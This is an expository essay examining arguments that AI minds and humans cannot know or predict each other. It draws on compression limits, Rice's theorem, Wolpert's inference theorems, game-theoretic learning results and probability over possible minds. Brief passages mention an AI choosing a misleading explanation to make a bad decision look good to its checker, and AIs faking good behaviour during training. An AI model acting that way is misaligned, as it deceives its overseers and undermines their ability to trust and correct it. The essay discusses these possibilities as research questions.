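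A human brain has more states than this counter, since 300 brain cells, each either active or silent, already have as many combinations. So the counter doesn't yet contradict step 3. But if the row had 10⁵⁰ switches, the counter would have far more states than any brain, which contains only about 10²⁶ atoms, and its description would be just as short.

The pigeonhole principle is sound. Someone would need a different state of mind for every place the counter could stop in order to remember exactly where it had stopped. But she needs only the rule to know how the counter works, and she can apply it to any state she is asked about. Similarly, a friend may know very well how you think without knowing everything in your head at the moment.

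Another example is Yampolskiy's candidate for a very small mind. He notes that if universal Turing machines count as minds, one of the smallest has only 22 instructions. Yet on an endless tape, it can enter infinitely many configurations.

### The shortest description

A better measure of how much there is to know about something is the length of its shortest complete description. Computer scientists call this its Kolmogorov complexity, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal machine. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) gives the example of the characters 01 repeated a million times, a string of two million characters that a one-line program can print. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

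The choice of machine makes little difference. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) gives the standard proof. We can run a program written for one machine on another by putting a simulator of the first machine in front of the program. The simulator has a fixed length, so the two machines' measurements of the same thing differ by at most a fixed amount.

Describing the counter takes a rule of fixed length and the number of switches. The number 300 takes nine bits in binary. Doubling the number of switches squares the number of states but adds only about one bit to the description. Yampolskiy proposed Kolmogorov complexity as a measure for minds in the same paper as the pigeonhole argument. He did not use it to correct that argument, though it can be used that way.

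1. There are 2ⁿ − 1 programs shorter than *n* bits.
2. So fewer than 2ⁿ things have a complete description shorter than *n* bits.
3. There are 2ᵐ programs of exactly *m* bits. If *m* is larger than *n*, the share of them with a description shorter than *n* bits is less than 2ⁿ/2ᵐ.
4. So a knower who has room only for descriptions shorter than *n* bits cannot hold a complete description of most longer programs.

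Fewer than one in a thousand programs ten bits longer than *n* have a description that would fit, and for programs thirty bits longer, the share is less than one in a billion.

This count is about the texts of programs, and different texts can produce the same behaviour. For example, a program may contain a million characters of comments that the computer ignores, and anyone who cares only about behaviour can ignore them too. But there are also infinitely many minds that behave differently, since each copy of M gives a different answer when asked for its favourite number. Only finitely many of these behaviours have descriptions shorter than *n* bits. So step 4 still holds after the repair, because for any finite knower there are minds whose behaviour it could not completely describe. We need infinity only to make this claim about all finite knowers at once, since 2ⁿ minds with different behaviour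 would be enough for a knower limited to descriptions shorter than *n* bits.

### Partial knowledge and outside help

Even the shortest complete description of a telephone directory is long, because nobody can work out one person's number from another's. Few people could memorise the directory, but anyone can look up a number in it and see that all the local numbers have the same number of digits.

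Rao formalizes this kind of partial knowledge by treating an AI as a function from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function that approximates it. If the explanation has a lower Kolmogorov complexity than the AI, it must differ from the AI on some inputs. Rao distinguishes the average error over the inputs the AI is likely to meet from the worst error on any input, and an explanation can have a small average error but a large worst error. Such an explanation would suit someone who wants to know how a chatbot usually behaves, but not someone worried about the one request in a million that makes it dangerous. Rao also shows that an explanation covering only a limited range of inputs can be much simpler than one covering them all.

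The limit of *n* bits applies to everything the knower can use, including the contents of any notebook, library or computer. Yampolskiy would reply that having a copy of something isn't the same as understanding it. He points out that any neural network could in principle be turned into an enormous tree of "if" statements, which people could read without understanding it. He's right that storage is not enough. But instruments also let people ask particular questions without reading everything that is stored. They can ask, for example, whether a loan application would have succeeded with a higher income, and the answer may be a single word.

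Suzuki and Wang's paper contains the newest form of the repaired argument. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can recover from it, to any precision, the probability that the AI gives to each possible answer. Let *Q* be the probability that an AI gives to the right answer to some question, and let *C* be the length of the shortest program that gets from the question to that answer. Apart from some small terms, they prove that

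length of the explanation + log₂(1/*Q*) ≥ *C*.

The proof turns the explanation into a description of the right answer. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the probability the AI gives each answer. At most 1/*Q* answers can have probability *Q* or higher, so about log₂(1/*Q*) more bits are enough to pick out an answer of probability *Q*. The explanation and those extra bits together describe the right answer, so they can't be shorter than its shortest description. If the right answer takes 10,000 bits to describe and the AI gives it a probability of 1 in 2²⁰⁰⁰, a completely faithful explanation needs at least about 8,000 bits. A better AI would give the right answer a higher probability, so its explanation would have to be longer.

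Suzuki and Wang conclude that in most applications people should give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter. They leave open how much an incomplete explanation must leave out. Their theorem is also weaker than it may look, because an answer is a description of itself, so *C* can never be much more than the length of the answer. If the answer is "yes" or "no", as in Yampolskiy's example of a mortgage application, the minimum set by the theorem is negligible. It could be much higher if the explanation also had to account for the network's internal activity, which they say one can treat as part of the output.

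Partial explanations can also mislead. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of theorems about what AI or its users cannot do, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) point out that many simple explanations may fit the same decision. A dishonest system could choose one that makes a bad decision look good, and the more it knew about the person checking, the better it could do this. So it matters who chooses the explanation, as well as how long it is.

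### Larger and smaller minds

Like the original, the repaired argument limits only what a smaller mind can know about a larger one. Suppose a complete description of an AI takes 10¹³ bits and a person can store only 10¹². The person can't hold a complete description of the AI. But if the AI can store 10¹³ bits and a complete description of the person takes 10¹², the AI could hold that description in a tenth of its storage.

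Size can make two minds unknowable to each other, but only if they are about equally large. Suppose Ann and Bea each have *n* bits of storage, full of incompressible memories. A complete description of Bea's current state would take up all *n* of Ann's bits, leaving her no room for her own memories or for thinking. Bea would have the same problem with Ann. Notebooks don't help if they count as part of their owners, because Bea would then have to describe Ann's notebook as well. If one mind were much larger, it would have room for a complete description of the other.

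Even for Ann and Bea, only complete knowledge of each other's current states is impossible. If the program that makes each of them think as she does takes up a hundredth of *n*, each can easily store the other's. If they run the same program, each can describe the other's in four words, "the same as mine".

### No procedure for every program

A mind with a short description may still be hard to predict. Fermat's last theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) observes that a program of under two dozen lines can search for a counterexample and halt if it finds one. A student could explain every line, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that the program would never halt.

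The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will ever halt. Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program. Rice's theorem extends his result to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, meaning a property that some programs have and others lack. For example, suppose a procedure could tell, for any program, whether it will ever print "boo". For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P without showing its output and prints "boo" if and only if P halts. The procedure would then solve the halting problem for every P, which is impossible.

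Brcic and Yampolskiy list some alarming consequences of Rice's theorem for AI, including that nobody can reliably recognise ahead of time that a superintelligence intends harm. But the theorem rules out only a single procedure that is right about every program. It can still be possible to prove something about a particular program, and to conclude otherwise is the same mistake as the one about whole numbers. Charlesworth mentions software from a team coordinated by Microsoft Research in Cambridge that has proved that certain operating-system programs will halt. Another team's software proves that particular programs will *not* halt. These tools don't contradict Turing or Rice, because they may fail to find a proof for some programs.

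Engineers can also choose to write programs they can prove things about. A loop that runs exactly a thousand times is bound to end. A typical language model does a limited number of calculations for each piece of text it produces, so it is easy to show that it will finish each piece. Harmlessness is much harder to prove, partly because nobody has defined it precisely enough. Yampolskiy's paper on control deliberately focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. A proof about one version of such a system might not cover the next. This difficulty is serious, but it comes from the system changing and would be just as serious if there were only a few possible minds.

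### Explanations as proofs

In his 2019 paper on explanation, Yampolskiy makes two claims about advanced AI. The first, unexplainability, is that some of its decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. The second, incomprehensibility, is that for some decisions no human could completely understand an accurate explanation. Besides the arguments from compression and from the gap in intelligence, he offers one from mathematical logic. He treats the ideal explanation of a decision as a proof that the decision is correct. A chess program, for example, might explain why it sacrificed its queen by proving that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. He then matches decisions with mathematical conjectures, and explanations with their proofs. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if a consistent set of axioms is strong enough for arithmetic and a computer could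 list them, some true statements cannot be proved from them. Yampolskiy infers that some decisions have no explanation.

He concedes that this matching need not preserve what the decisions are about, which seems to undo much of the argument. Pairing a decision with an unprovable conjecture doesn't make the decision inexplicable, because the two need not have anything to do with each other. If an explanation only has to show how the AI reached its decision, there is always a proof, because anyone with enough time can check a finite computation step by step. There may well be no proof that a decision was the *best* one. But the AI often won't have such a proof either, and may have sacrificed the queen because the resulting positions looked promising.

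Yampolskiy's argument from compression also moves from a claim about some cases to a claim about a particular one. Some strings can't be shortened, but it takes further evidence to show that the reasons for a particular decision are among them. He considers the suggestion that an AI could restrict itself to decisions it can explain, and objects that it would then sometimes have to pass over the best decision, which could itself be unsafe. This is a fair objection, but it implies that people could have explanations if they were willing to sometimes accept a worse decision.

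In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy mark both claims as not proven, which is notable because Yampolskiy is the author of the claims. They list the assumptions on which each depends:

| Result | Proven, according to the survey? | Assumptions attached |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplainability | No | An explanation is a proof; some truths are unprovable, or truth is undefinable within the system; the explainer is honest or the full model is available |
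| Incomprehensibility | No | An explanation is a proof; proofs may be impossible to verify or too long for a person to survey, or truth is undefinable within the system; the explainer is honest or the full model is available |
| Charlesworth's comprehensibility theorem | Yes | To comprehend software is to produce correct proofs about how it does in a game of halting problems |

They add that the 2019 paper does not specify what accuracy is measured against and defines understanding only vaguely, as checking a proof. They also say that one claim that could support incomprehensibility, that some proofs are too long for people to survey, is unproven.

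Charlesworth's theorem is about a game in which two players receive the text of a program and try to decide whether it halts. A player can win by being right when the other is wrong, or by proving the right answer and proving that the other player will not give it. One player is an agent A, which may be a person, a machine or a group, and the other is software S. A comprehends S, in the theorem's sense, if A can prove, for every program, whether S gives a wrong answer, and can prove what answer S gives whenever a proof of this exists. A must also be able to prove that S's outputs are answers to halting problems, and to draw a few simple logical consequences. The theorem is that if A comprehends S, A can prove that S loses to A on some program.

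Charlesworth illustrates the idea with a program called CheckMate, which queries S about whether CheckMate itself will halt. CheckMate runs forever if S answers that it will halt, and halts if S answers that it won't. If S never answers, CheckMate waits forever. So S can't give the right answer. But if A can prove that S gives a particular wrong answer, A knows that the other answer is right. If A can prove that S doesn't give a wrong answer, A can conclude that S never answers, and therefore that CheckMate never halts.

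It follows that no agent can comprehend software that has all of the agent's own ability at this game, because the agent could then settle a program that the software could not. This includes software that exactly simulates the agent. The theorem doesn't require the agent to be infallible, and it applies to people working with computers. But a person and a computer then count as one agent, so the theorem doesn't prevent them from together comprehending a simulation of the person alone. Extending the result to human self-knowledge requires a further assumption, that fully understanding something in nature requires being able to prove things about a program that accurately simulates it. Charlesworth adapts this assumption from the computer scientist Donald Knuth and neither accepts nor rejects it.

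The theorem is an obstacle to comprehending a mind that can do everything we can. But its standard of comprehension is extremely high, since A must be able to tell for *every* program whether S is wrong about it. Very few people know their friends this thoroughly. S may also be better than A at almost everything and still fail on CheckMate, so the theorem does not rule out comprehending a more capable system. Charlesworth concludes that the theorem appears to restrict only what an agent can prove about itself. The theorem leaves open whether two agents could comprehend each other, with each able to find a program on which the other fails.

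## Whether two minds can predict each other

Ann and Bea each put down a penny at the same moment. Ann wins if the coins match, and Bea wins if they differ. Suppose Ann writes down a prediction of Bea's coin before each round, and Bea reads it and plays the opposite side. Ann's prediction is then wrong every time. Being cleverer wouldn't help Ann, and neither would a perfect scan of Bea's brain, because her prediction helps cause Bea's choice. Logicians call this a diagonal argument, after a proof in which Georg Cantor changed every entry on the diagonal of a table. Charlesworth's program CheckMate uses the same method.

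Let *r*(*p*) be what Bea does when she hears the prediction *p*. The prediction is correct only if *r*(*p*) = *p*. In matching pennies, *r* swaps heads and tails, so no prediction is correct. But if Ann and Bea want to meet for lunch and Ann predicts that Bea will go to the café, Bea goes to the café. If Ann had said the park, Bea would have gone to the park. So hearing a prediction doesn't make it false unless the hearer has a reason to falsify it.

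Ann could keep her predictions secret, but Bea might be good at prediction too. Ann plays what she expects from Bea, and Bea plays the opposite of what she expects from Ann. If both predicted correctly and acted on their predictions, the coins would have to both match and differ, which is impossible. One of them could still predict the other every time.

They might settle for predicting probabilities. If both toss their coins fairly, each can correctly predict that the other will play heads with probability one half, and that each will win about half the rounds. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing hers alone. But Bea doesn't have to toss her coin. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 1996) shows that every method of forecasting has an opponent that defeats it. The opponent plays heads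 whenever the method gives heads a probability of one half or less, and tails otherwise, so the forecast is wrong by at least one half in every round.

### Two boxes with lamps

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proves a theorem of this kind about anything that predicts, observes or remembers. The theorem relies on four definitions.

- A *device* is a pair of functions, X and Y, on the set of all possible histories of the universe. X gives the device's setup in each history, and Y gives its conclusion, which is yes in some histories and no in others.
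- A device *weakly infers* a quantity if, for each value the quantity can take, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does it have this value?" in every history with that setup.
- One device infers another if it weakly infers the other's conclusion.
- Two devices are *distinguishable* if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other.

The theorem is that no two distinguishable devices can weakly infer each other. We can picture each device as a box with a dial and a lamp that lights for yes. If the first box infers the second, some position of its dial must guarantee a correct answer to "Is the other lamp lit?", so the two lamps agree. If the second box infers the first, some position of its dial must guarantee a correct answer to "Is the other lamp dark?", so the two lamps differ. Because the boxes are distinguishable, some possible history has both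 dials in these positions. In that history the lamps would have to both agree and differ, which is impossible.

This works like matching pennies, except that neither side has to be trying to win. Wolpert makes no assumption about the laws of physics or the speed of the devices. The theorem applies even if they can compute things that no Turing machine can, or if they answer after the event. He restated the theory in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), where he stresses that the limits follow from the definition of a device alone.

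The theorem depends on the dials being independent. If a rod joined them so that both boxes were always set to the same question, the lamps could agree whenever the question was "Is the other lamp lit?" and differ whenever it was "Is the other lamp dark?" Both boxes would then always be right.

The theorem also applies only to devices that are guaranteed to be correct. Wolpert considers fallible devices with two setups each, all equally likely and statistically independent. He measures accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, and proves that the product of the two devices' accuracies is at most 1/4. Both devices can reach 1/2 by answering one of the two questions perfectly and guessing at the other, which makes them right three-quarters of the time on average. That much mutual knowledge would be useful for many purposes.

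Another of his results looks more like mutual unknowability. He calls a device self-aware if it also records which question it is answering. If two such devices can each ask only finitely many questions, at least one of them cannot ask about every combination of question and answer that the other might produce. Suppose the first can ask *n* questions. With two possible answers to each, it has 2*n* combinations, so the second needs at least 2*n* questions to ask about them all. The second then has at least 4*n* combinations, so the first would need at least 4*n* questions, but it has only *n*. If the devices could ask infinitely many questions, this obstacle to mutual knowledge would disappear, because doubling an infinite list doesn't make it any larger.

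### Learning from repeated play

People who play the same game many times can learn to predict each other. A strategy in a repeated game is a rule for what to do after every possible sequence of past moves. Suppose that before play begins, Ann assigns probabilities to the strategies Bea might be using, and that she updates them by the rules of probability as she watches. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Ann will learn to predict Bea if her initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some positive probability, however small, to Bea's actual strategy. If both players have a grain of truth and always choose the best response to their beliefs, their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

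For example, suppose Bea's strategy involves no randomness and Ann gives it a probability of 1/1024 at the start. Bea's strategy is certain to produce her moves, so Ann must give the whole sequence of those moves a probability of at least 1/1024. That probability is the product of the probabilities Ann gave to each move in turn. Each time she gave Bea's actual move a probability of one half or less, the product fell by at least half. This can happen at most ten times, even if they play forever. The limit would still be ten if Ann had spread the rest of her belief over infinitely many other strategies.

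The hard part is having the grain of truth. Nachbar considers two players who know the payoffs of a game, repeat it forever, care less about later rounds than earlier ones, and always choose a best response to their beliefs. He marks out some of the strategies as "conventional", such as all those that a finite program could carry out. The set has to be neutral, which means roughly that it ignores the payoffs, treats both players and all moves alike, includes trivial variants of its members, doesn't shrink when a player has more moves available, and contains a non-random version of any random strategy in it. One would like two things to be true:

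1. whenever both players use conventional strategies, each learns to predict how play will continue;
2. each player has a conventional strategy that is a best response to her belief.

According to Nachbar's theorem, no beliefs make both statements true for both players if the players are impatient enough and neither has a strategy that is at least as good as her others whatever the opponent does. In matching pennies and several other games, this holds however patient the players are.

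The proof is another diagonal argument. For any non-random conventional strategy of Ann's, Bea has a conventional strategy that beats it in every round. If Ann could learn to predict Bea's strategy, she would see that she would keep losing, and she would change her play. So her original strategy was not a best response. Random strategies don't help her, because a random strategy can be a best response only if the non-random versions of it are too.

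Nachbar's example has only three conventional strategies: always heads, always tails, and tossing a fair coin. Ann gives each of them some probability. Her best plan is to play either side on the first day and then keep copying Bea's first play. Bea's best plan is to keep playing the opposite of Ann's first play. Suppose both start with heads. From then on Ann plays heads and Bea plays tails, so Ann loses every day. But Ann has seen Bea play heads once and tails afterwards, which only a coin toss could produce, so even after ten thousand tails in a row she still believes that Bea is tossing a coin. She sees no reason to change her plan, since every choice does equally well against a coin.

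Adding more strategies to the set doesn't solve the problem, because the best responses also become more complicated and again fall outside it. Nachbar concluded in the published 1997 version that, in many games, each player will choose a strategy that the other was certain she would not play. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 2003) extended the result to a more general class of beliefs.

Players can get stuck even when they want the same thing. If Ann and Bea both win when their coins match but start with different sides, each may keep switching to the side the other just played, so they never match. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar's requirement is too strong because players need to be able to learn only the play that is actually optimal, not every possible way of playing. Norman shows that under this weaker condition, rational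 players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games, including coordination games like Ann and Bea's. Opposed interests are therefore much harder to overcome than the variety of possible strategies.

### Ice cream and milkshakes

In some games, the players' starting beliefs cannot explain these failures. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed this in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) by making each player uncertain about what the other wants. In their example, Ann and Bea play matching pennies for snacks. Bea buys Ann an ice cream cone if both coins show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. Ann buys Bea a coke if Ann plays heads and Bea plays tails, and a bag of chips if Ann plays tails and Bea plays heads. Neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

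Suppose first that both care only about today's round. If both are sure to play a particular side, they can't both have predicted well, for the reason that applied to Ann and Bea's original game. So for both to predict well, at least one of them must choose at random, and the other must know roughly with what probability. But a perfectly rational player chooses at random only if she expects exactly the same benefit from both sides. If Bea thinks that Ann will play heads with probability 0.127, and *u* is the value Bea puts on each result, this requires

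0.127 *u*(buy cone) + 0.873 *u*(eat chips) = 0.127 *u*(drink coke) + 0.873 *u*(buy shake).

Bea's forecast can depend only on her initial beliefs and the moves so far. After ten rounds, there are 4¹⁰ possible histories, or about a million, so there are at most about that many such equations. If Bea's tastes were drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy any of these equations is zero. The same is true on every later day, and for Ann. So on every day, at least one of them predicts badly.

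Foster and Young extend this to players who plan ahead. They start with a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every Nash equilibrium gives each action a positive probability. They add a small random amount to each payoff once, before play begins. The players know the distribution of these amounts but not each other's payoffs. The players are perfectly rational, discount the future, and learn only from the actions they observe. Foster and Young say that a player learns to predict if the average squared error of the player's forecasts shrinks to zero, which allows occasional bad forecasts. They prove that if the range of the random amounts is small enough, then for almost all payoffs, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict.

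The theorem covers all starting beliefs and methods of learning, but it assumes very strict rationality. It would not apply to a player who tossed a coin whenever two choices seemed nearly equal, and real people presumably do something like this. The theorem also assumes that the players' tastes are private. If both players knew that the prize was one dollar, they could work out the equilibrium and know each other's strategy from the start.

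### Making room for other predictors

Guaranteeing a grain of truth requires a set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano showed how to construct one in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). An oracle here is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle. Theirs answers questions about programs that can consult the oracle. When asked whether a program will output "heads" with probability greater than *p*, it answers yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

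Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will play heads with probability greater than one half, then plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If the probability were higher than one half, the oracle would say yes and the program would always play tails, so the probability of heads would be zero. If it were lower, the oracle would say no and the program would always play heads. The probability must therefore be exactly one half, and the oracle makes this true by answering yes half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle can answer consistently about all such programs at once.

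Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this idea in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). They constructed an infinite class of strategies that includes every computable one, as well as the best responses to a wide range of beliefs about the class. An agent with suitable beliefs therefore has a grain of truth even when its opponents reason as it does. No computer could implement the oracle, but they showed that one could approximate it as closely as desired. A less obvious limitation is that all the agents consult the same oracle, and its random answers help determine which equilibrium they play.

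*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) considers agents that regard themselves as part of the universe they are predicting. Each agent's beliefs are a weighted mixture of possible universes. If this mixture contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives some weight to the actual universe, the agent's predictions become accurate over time. Agents that share a universe then predict themselves and each other consistently, including what each predicts that the others will predict, and so on without end. The paper calls the grain-of-truth assumption "a very powerful one", and the result does not show that real agents would satisfy it.

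### Programs that read each other

Perhaps Ann and Bea could do without learning if each could read the other's mind directly. Nachbar describes a version of this idea from the economist Ken Binmore, in which each player is a decision procedure that receives a description of the other and then chooses a move. In matching pennies, no procedure can respond optimally to every other procedure. The economist David Canning showed that limiting players to certain classes of procedures solves this problem in many other games, but those classes have built-in rules for choosing between equilibria.

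One way to predict a program is to run it. But if Ann's program runs Bea's and Bea's runs Ann's, neither will ever finish. If instead Bea's program always stops within a million steps and Ann's has two million, Ann's program can run Bea's and copy its move, but Bea's can't do the same to Ann's. As with the limit on storage, the player with more resources can have complete knowledge of the other.

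Programs can do better when their interests partly agree. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz considered players who submit programs that can read each other's text. One such program cooperates if the other's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, the programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting something else. The programs only compare texts, so neither has to run the other, but an extra space in one would make both defect.

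Mihaly Barasz and colleagues removed this weakness in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs will cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. If S were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates and so would cooperate itself, making S true. The system can prove this conditional, so it can also prove S. Given enough time to search, both programs find the proofs they need. They can predict each other perfectly even if they are written quite differently.

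### Two copies of one mind

The limits shown by the negative results don't depend on an infinity of possible minds. They would apply even if only two minds were possible, or only one kind of mind, though someone might still cite them to support the last two steps of the argument for mutual unknowability, that any given AI is unknowable to us and we to it. Wolpert describes a toy universe with five possible histories and two distinguishable devices that are copies of each other. One copy infers the other, but by his theorem the second can't infer the first.

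Copies can also fail to predict each other in a game that Nachbar calls a variant of Chicken. Each player chooses X or Y. If both choose X they get nothing, and if both choose Y they get 1 each. If they choose differently, the one who chose X gets 10 and the other gets 9. Two copies of a non-random strategy, given the same information, will always make the same choice, so they never get more than 1. If either copy could predict the other's choice, it would switch. So a non-random strategy is never a best response to beliefs that would let a player learn to predict her own copy. Nachbar concludes that "some degree of naiveté is unavoidable," because players can't always consider whatever is best for themselves possible for their opponent.

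Brcic and Yampolskiy include Wolpert's limits and the unpredictability of rational agents in their survey. They trace most such results to "capacity disparity", a difference in size between two related things. This fits Wolpert's result about self-aware devices, which depends on counting questions, but it fits the two boxes less well, since they can be the same size. Brcic and Yampolskiy also sketch a proof that copying an agent can create opponents, so agents with the same design don't necessarily have the same interests.

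The variety of possible opponents matters to someone who wants one forecasting method that works against all of them. Nachbar notes that there are uncountably many strategies, too many to put in a list, but only countably many finite histories to learn from. But he says countability is not the central issue, and his own example needs only three strategies.

These limits also apply mainly to the players themselves. Foster and Young point out that an observer may see regularities in a game whose players can't predict each other. For example, suppose that in matching pennies each player assumes the other will play heads as often as in the past, and chooses the best response. In the long run, the share of heads each plays approaches one half, as in the equilibrium, although the players may never choose at random. In some other games, players who follow this rule go through cycles of moves, which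 according to Nachbar are obvious to an outside analyst but go unnoticed by the players.

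## How probability is spread over possible minds

Step 5 of the argument for mutual unknowability is that an AI is in effect an arbitrary member of mind design space. This suggests a lottery with one ticket for every possible mind, in which developers draw a ticket and build the corresponding mind. If there are infinitely many possible minds, the lottery cannot make them all equally likely to be drawn, although most people who imagine it assume that it does.

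### Why the lottery can't be fair

Suppose that the possible minds are countable and that each has the same probability *p*.

1. If *p* is greater than zero, any set of more than 1/*p* minds has a total probability greater than 1, which is impossible.
2. If *p* is zero, the probabilities of all the minds add up to zero. But some mind is certain to come up, so they have to add up to 1.
3. So no value of *p* works, and there is no uniform probability distribution on a countably infinite set.

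The second line assumes that we can add up probabilities over infinitely many possibilities. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti rejected this assumption, and without it one can define a lottery in which every mind has probability zero. But nobody could run that lottery by tossing coins. A procedure that picks a mind does so after finitely many tosses, so any mind it can pick has a probability greater than zero.

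Any probability distribution over an infinite list of minds puts almost all of its probability on finitely many of them. If we go down the list adding up the probabilities, the total gets as close to 1 as we like, so it passes 0.999999 after finitely many minds. The infinitely many remaining minds have a combined probability of less than a millionth. The same reasoning works for a trillionth, or for any other positive number, however small.

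Suppose you toss a coin until it lands heads, and call the number of tosses *n*. You then toss it *n* more times to choose a string of *n* zeros and ones. Length *n* has probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is one half for one bit and one quarter for two. Any finite string could come up, and infinitely many strings are longer than 40 bits. But to get one of those, you would have to start with 40 tails in a row, which has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

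There could be infinitely many minds too large for people to understand, and it could still be almost certain that nobody will ever build one. But a distribution could also concentrate on minds far larger than ours, and the proof doesn't establish which minds are likely.

### How many minds and how much uncertainty

A finite set of minds may still be vast. In the coin example, more than two trillion strings have 40 bits or fewer. But the number of possibilities is a poor guide to how uncertain we are. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify the actual possibility. To calculate it, we multiply each possibility's probability *p* by log₂(1/*p*) and add up the results.

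| Possible designs | How likely they are | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | All equally likely | 4 bits |
| Infinitely many | As in the coin example | 4 bits |
| 2¹⁰⁰ + 1 | One has probability 99 per cent; the others share the rest equally | about 1.1 bits |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | All equally likely | 100 bits |

In the coin example, a particular string of *n* bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ, so it takes 2*n* bits to identify. The average *n* is 2, so the entropy is four bits. We are therefore no more uncertain about a draw from this infinite set than about a draw from sixteen equally likely designs. We are even less uncertain in the third case, although it has more than a million trillion trillion designs.

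Conversely, entropy can be high even when the design is easy to guess. If the third case had two to the trillionth power unlikely designs instead, the entropy would be about ten billion bits, because identifying one of them would take so many bits in the rare cases where one came up. But someone who always guessed the likely design would still be right 99 times out of 100.

People also rarely need to know exactly which mind they are dealing with. Suppose a delivery robot could have any of a trillion equally likely designs, and 999 out of every 1,000 of them stop at red lights. The entropy of the design is about 40 bits, but the entropy of the answer to "Will it stop at a red light?" is only about 0.01 bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question can't have more than one bit of entropy, however many minds there are. But two equally likely designs are enough to reach that limit if one stops and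 the other drives on.

Questions with many possible answers leave more room for uncertainty. Predicting the next thousand words a chatbot will write, for example, is much harder than predicting whether they will be in English. But the number of possible answers may be a poor guide to the difficulty. In a 2024 paper, van Rooij and colleagues argued that no one could feasibly produce human-like intelligence by learning from data. According to Gyges in *Counting Arguments and AI*, their argument relies on there being about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations in a fifteen-minute conversation. Gyges replies that nearly all of these are nonsense that no sensible algorithm would produce, and that the rest resemble one another, so a system can learn about many of them at once.

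### Four ways to draw a mind

Anyone who calls an AI an arbitrary mind has to say how it would be drawn. Every mind could have an equal chance if their size were limited, for example to Yudkowsky's trillion bits. About half of all strings within that limit have the full trillion bits, and fewer than one in a million are shorter by 20 bits or more. Nearly all of them are also incompressible, so no person could hold a complete description of a typical one in mind.

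This lottery would support most of the argument for unknowability, but that result depends on the limit, which is arbitrary. With a limit of a thousand bits, a person could copy out any of the strings in an hour. Almost none of the strings in either lottery would be a mind, and nobody knows what the typical mind among them would be like.

Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin developed the length-weighted prior, a measure that needs no limit and halves a program's weight with each added bit. If every string counted as a program, each added bit would also double the number of programs, so every length would have the same total weight and the sum would be infinite. The prior therefore uses a machine that can tell where a program ends, so that no program is the beginning of another. If we feed such a machine coin tosses, it reads any given program of *n* bits with probability 2⁻ⁿ. A program of 100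 bits is then about a billion times as likely as one of 130 bits.

The weights depend on the choice of machine, just as Kolmogorov complexity does. If simulating one machine on another takes a program of 100 bits, the weight of the same behaviour may differ by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰. Computer scientists often ignore this difference because it is at most a constant. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith says it isn't clear when such constants matter. They would matter a good deal to someone estimating the probability of a particular kind of AI.

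A third measure applies to neural networks. Each possible setting of a network's weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training starts from a random point. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the chance that the network at this random point would already behave like the trained version of Pythia 31M, a small language model. They moved away from the trained weights in random directions and measured how far they could go before the network's predictions changed by more than a small amount. From these distances they estimated the size of the region of similar networks. They put the chance at about one in a number written as 1 followed by 360 million zeros.

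The estimate is rough. A region may extend much further in a few directions than in most others, and random directions usually miss its full length, so the method tends to underestimate the region's size. Scherlis and Belrose corrected for some of this by testing the promising directions more often, but they don't know how close they came to the true value. They also measured only the region around one set of weights, which leaves out networks elsewhere in the space that behave the same way.

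Companies routinely produce language models by training, but nobody will get one by choosing weights at random. The share of the space of possible weights that a network occupies therefore can't be the probability that training will produce it. That share might still affect which network training finds among those that perform equally well.

The measure that matters for step 5 comes from the actual process of making AI systems. Developers choose a network's design, data and rewards, and chance determines things like the starting weights and the order of the examples. If developers could repeat the process a thousand times, the share of runs that produced a certain kind of mind would estimate its probability. They also rarely start from nothing. Gyges points out that "we are searching from where we are," because people build from what they already have, which is data that is mostly human and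 AI systems that resemble their successors.

### Equal chances of what?

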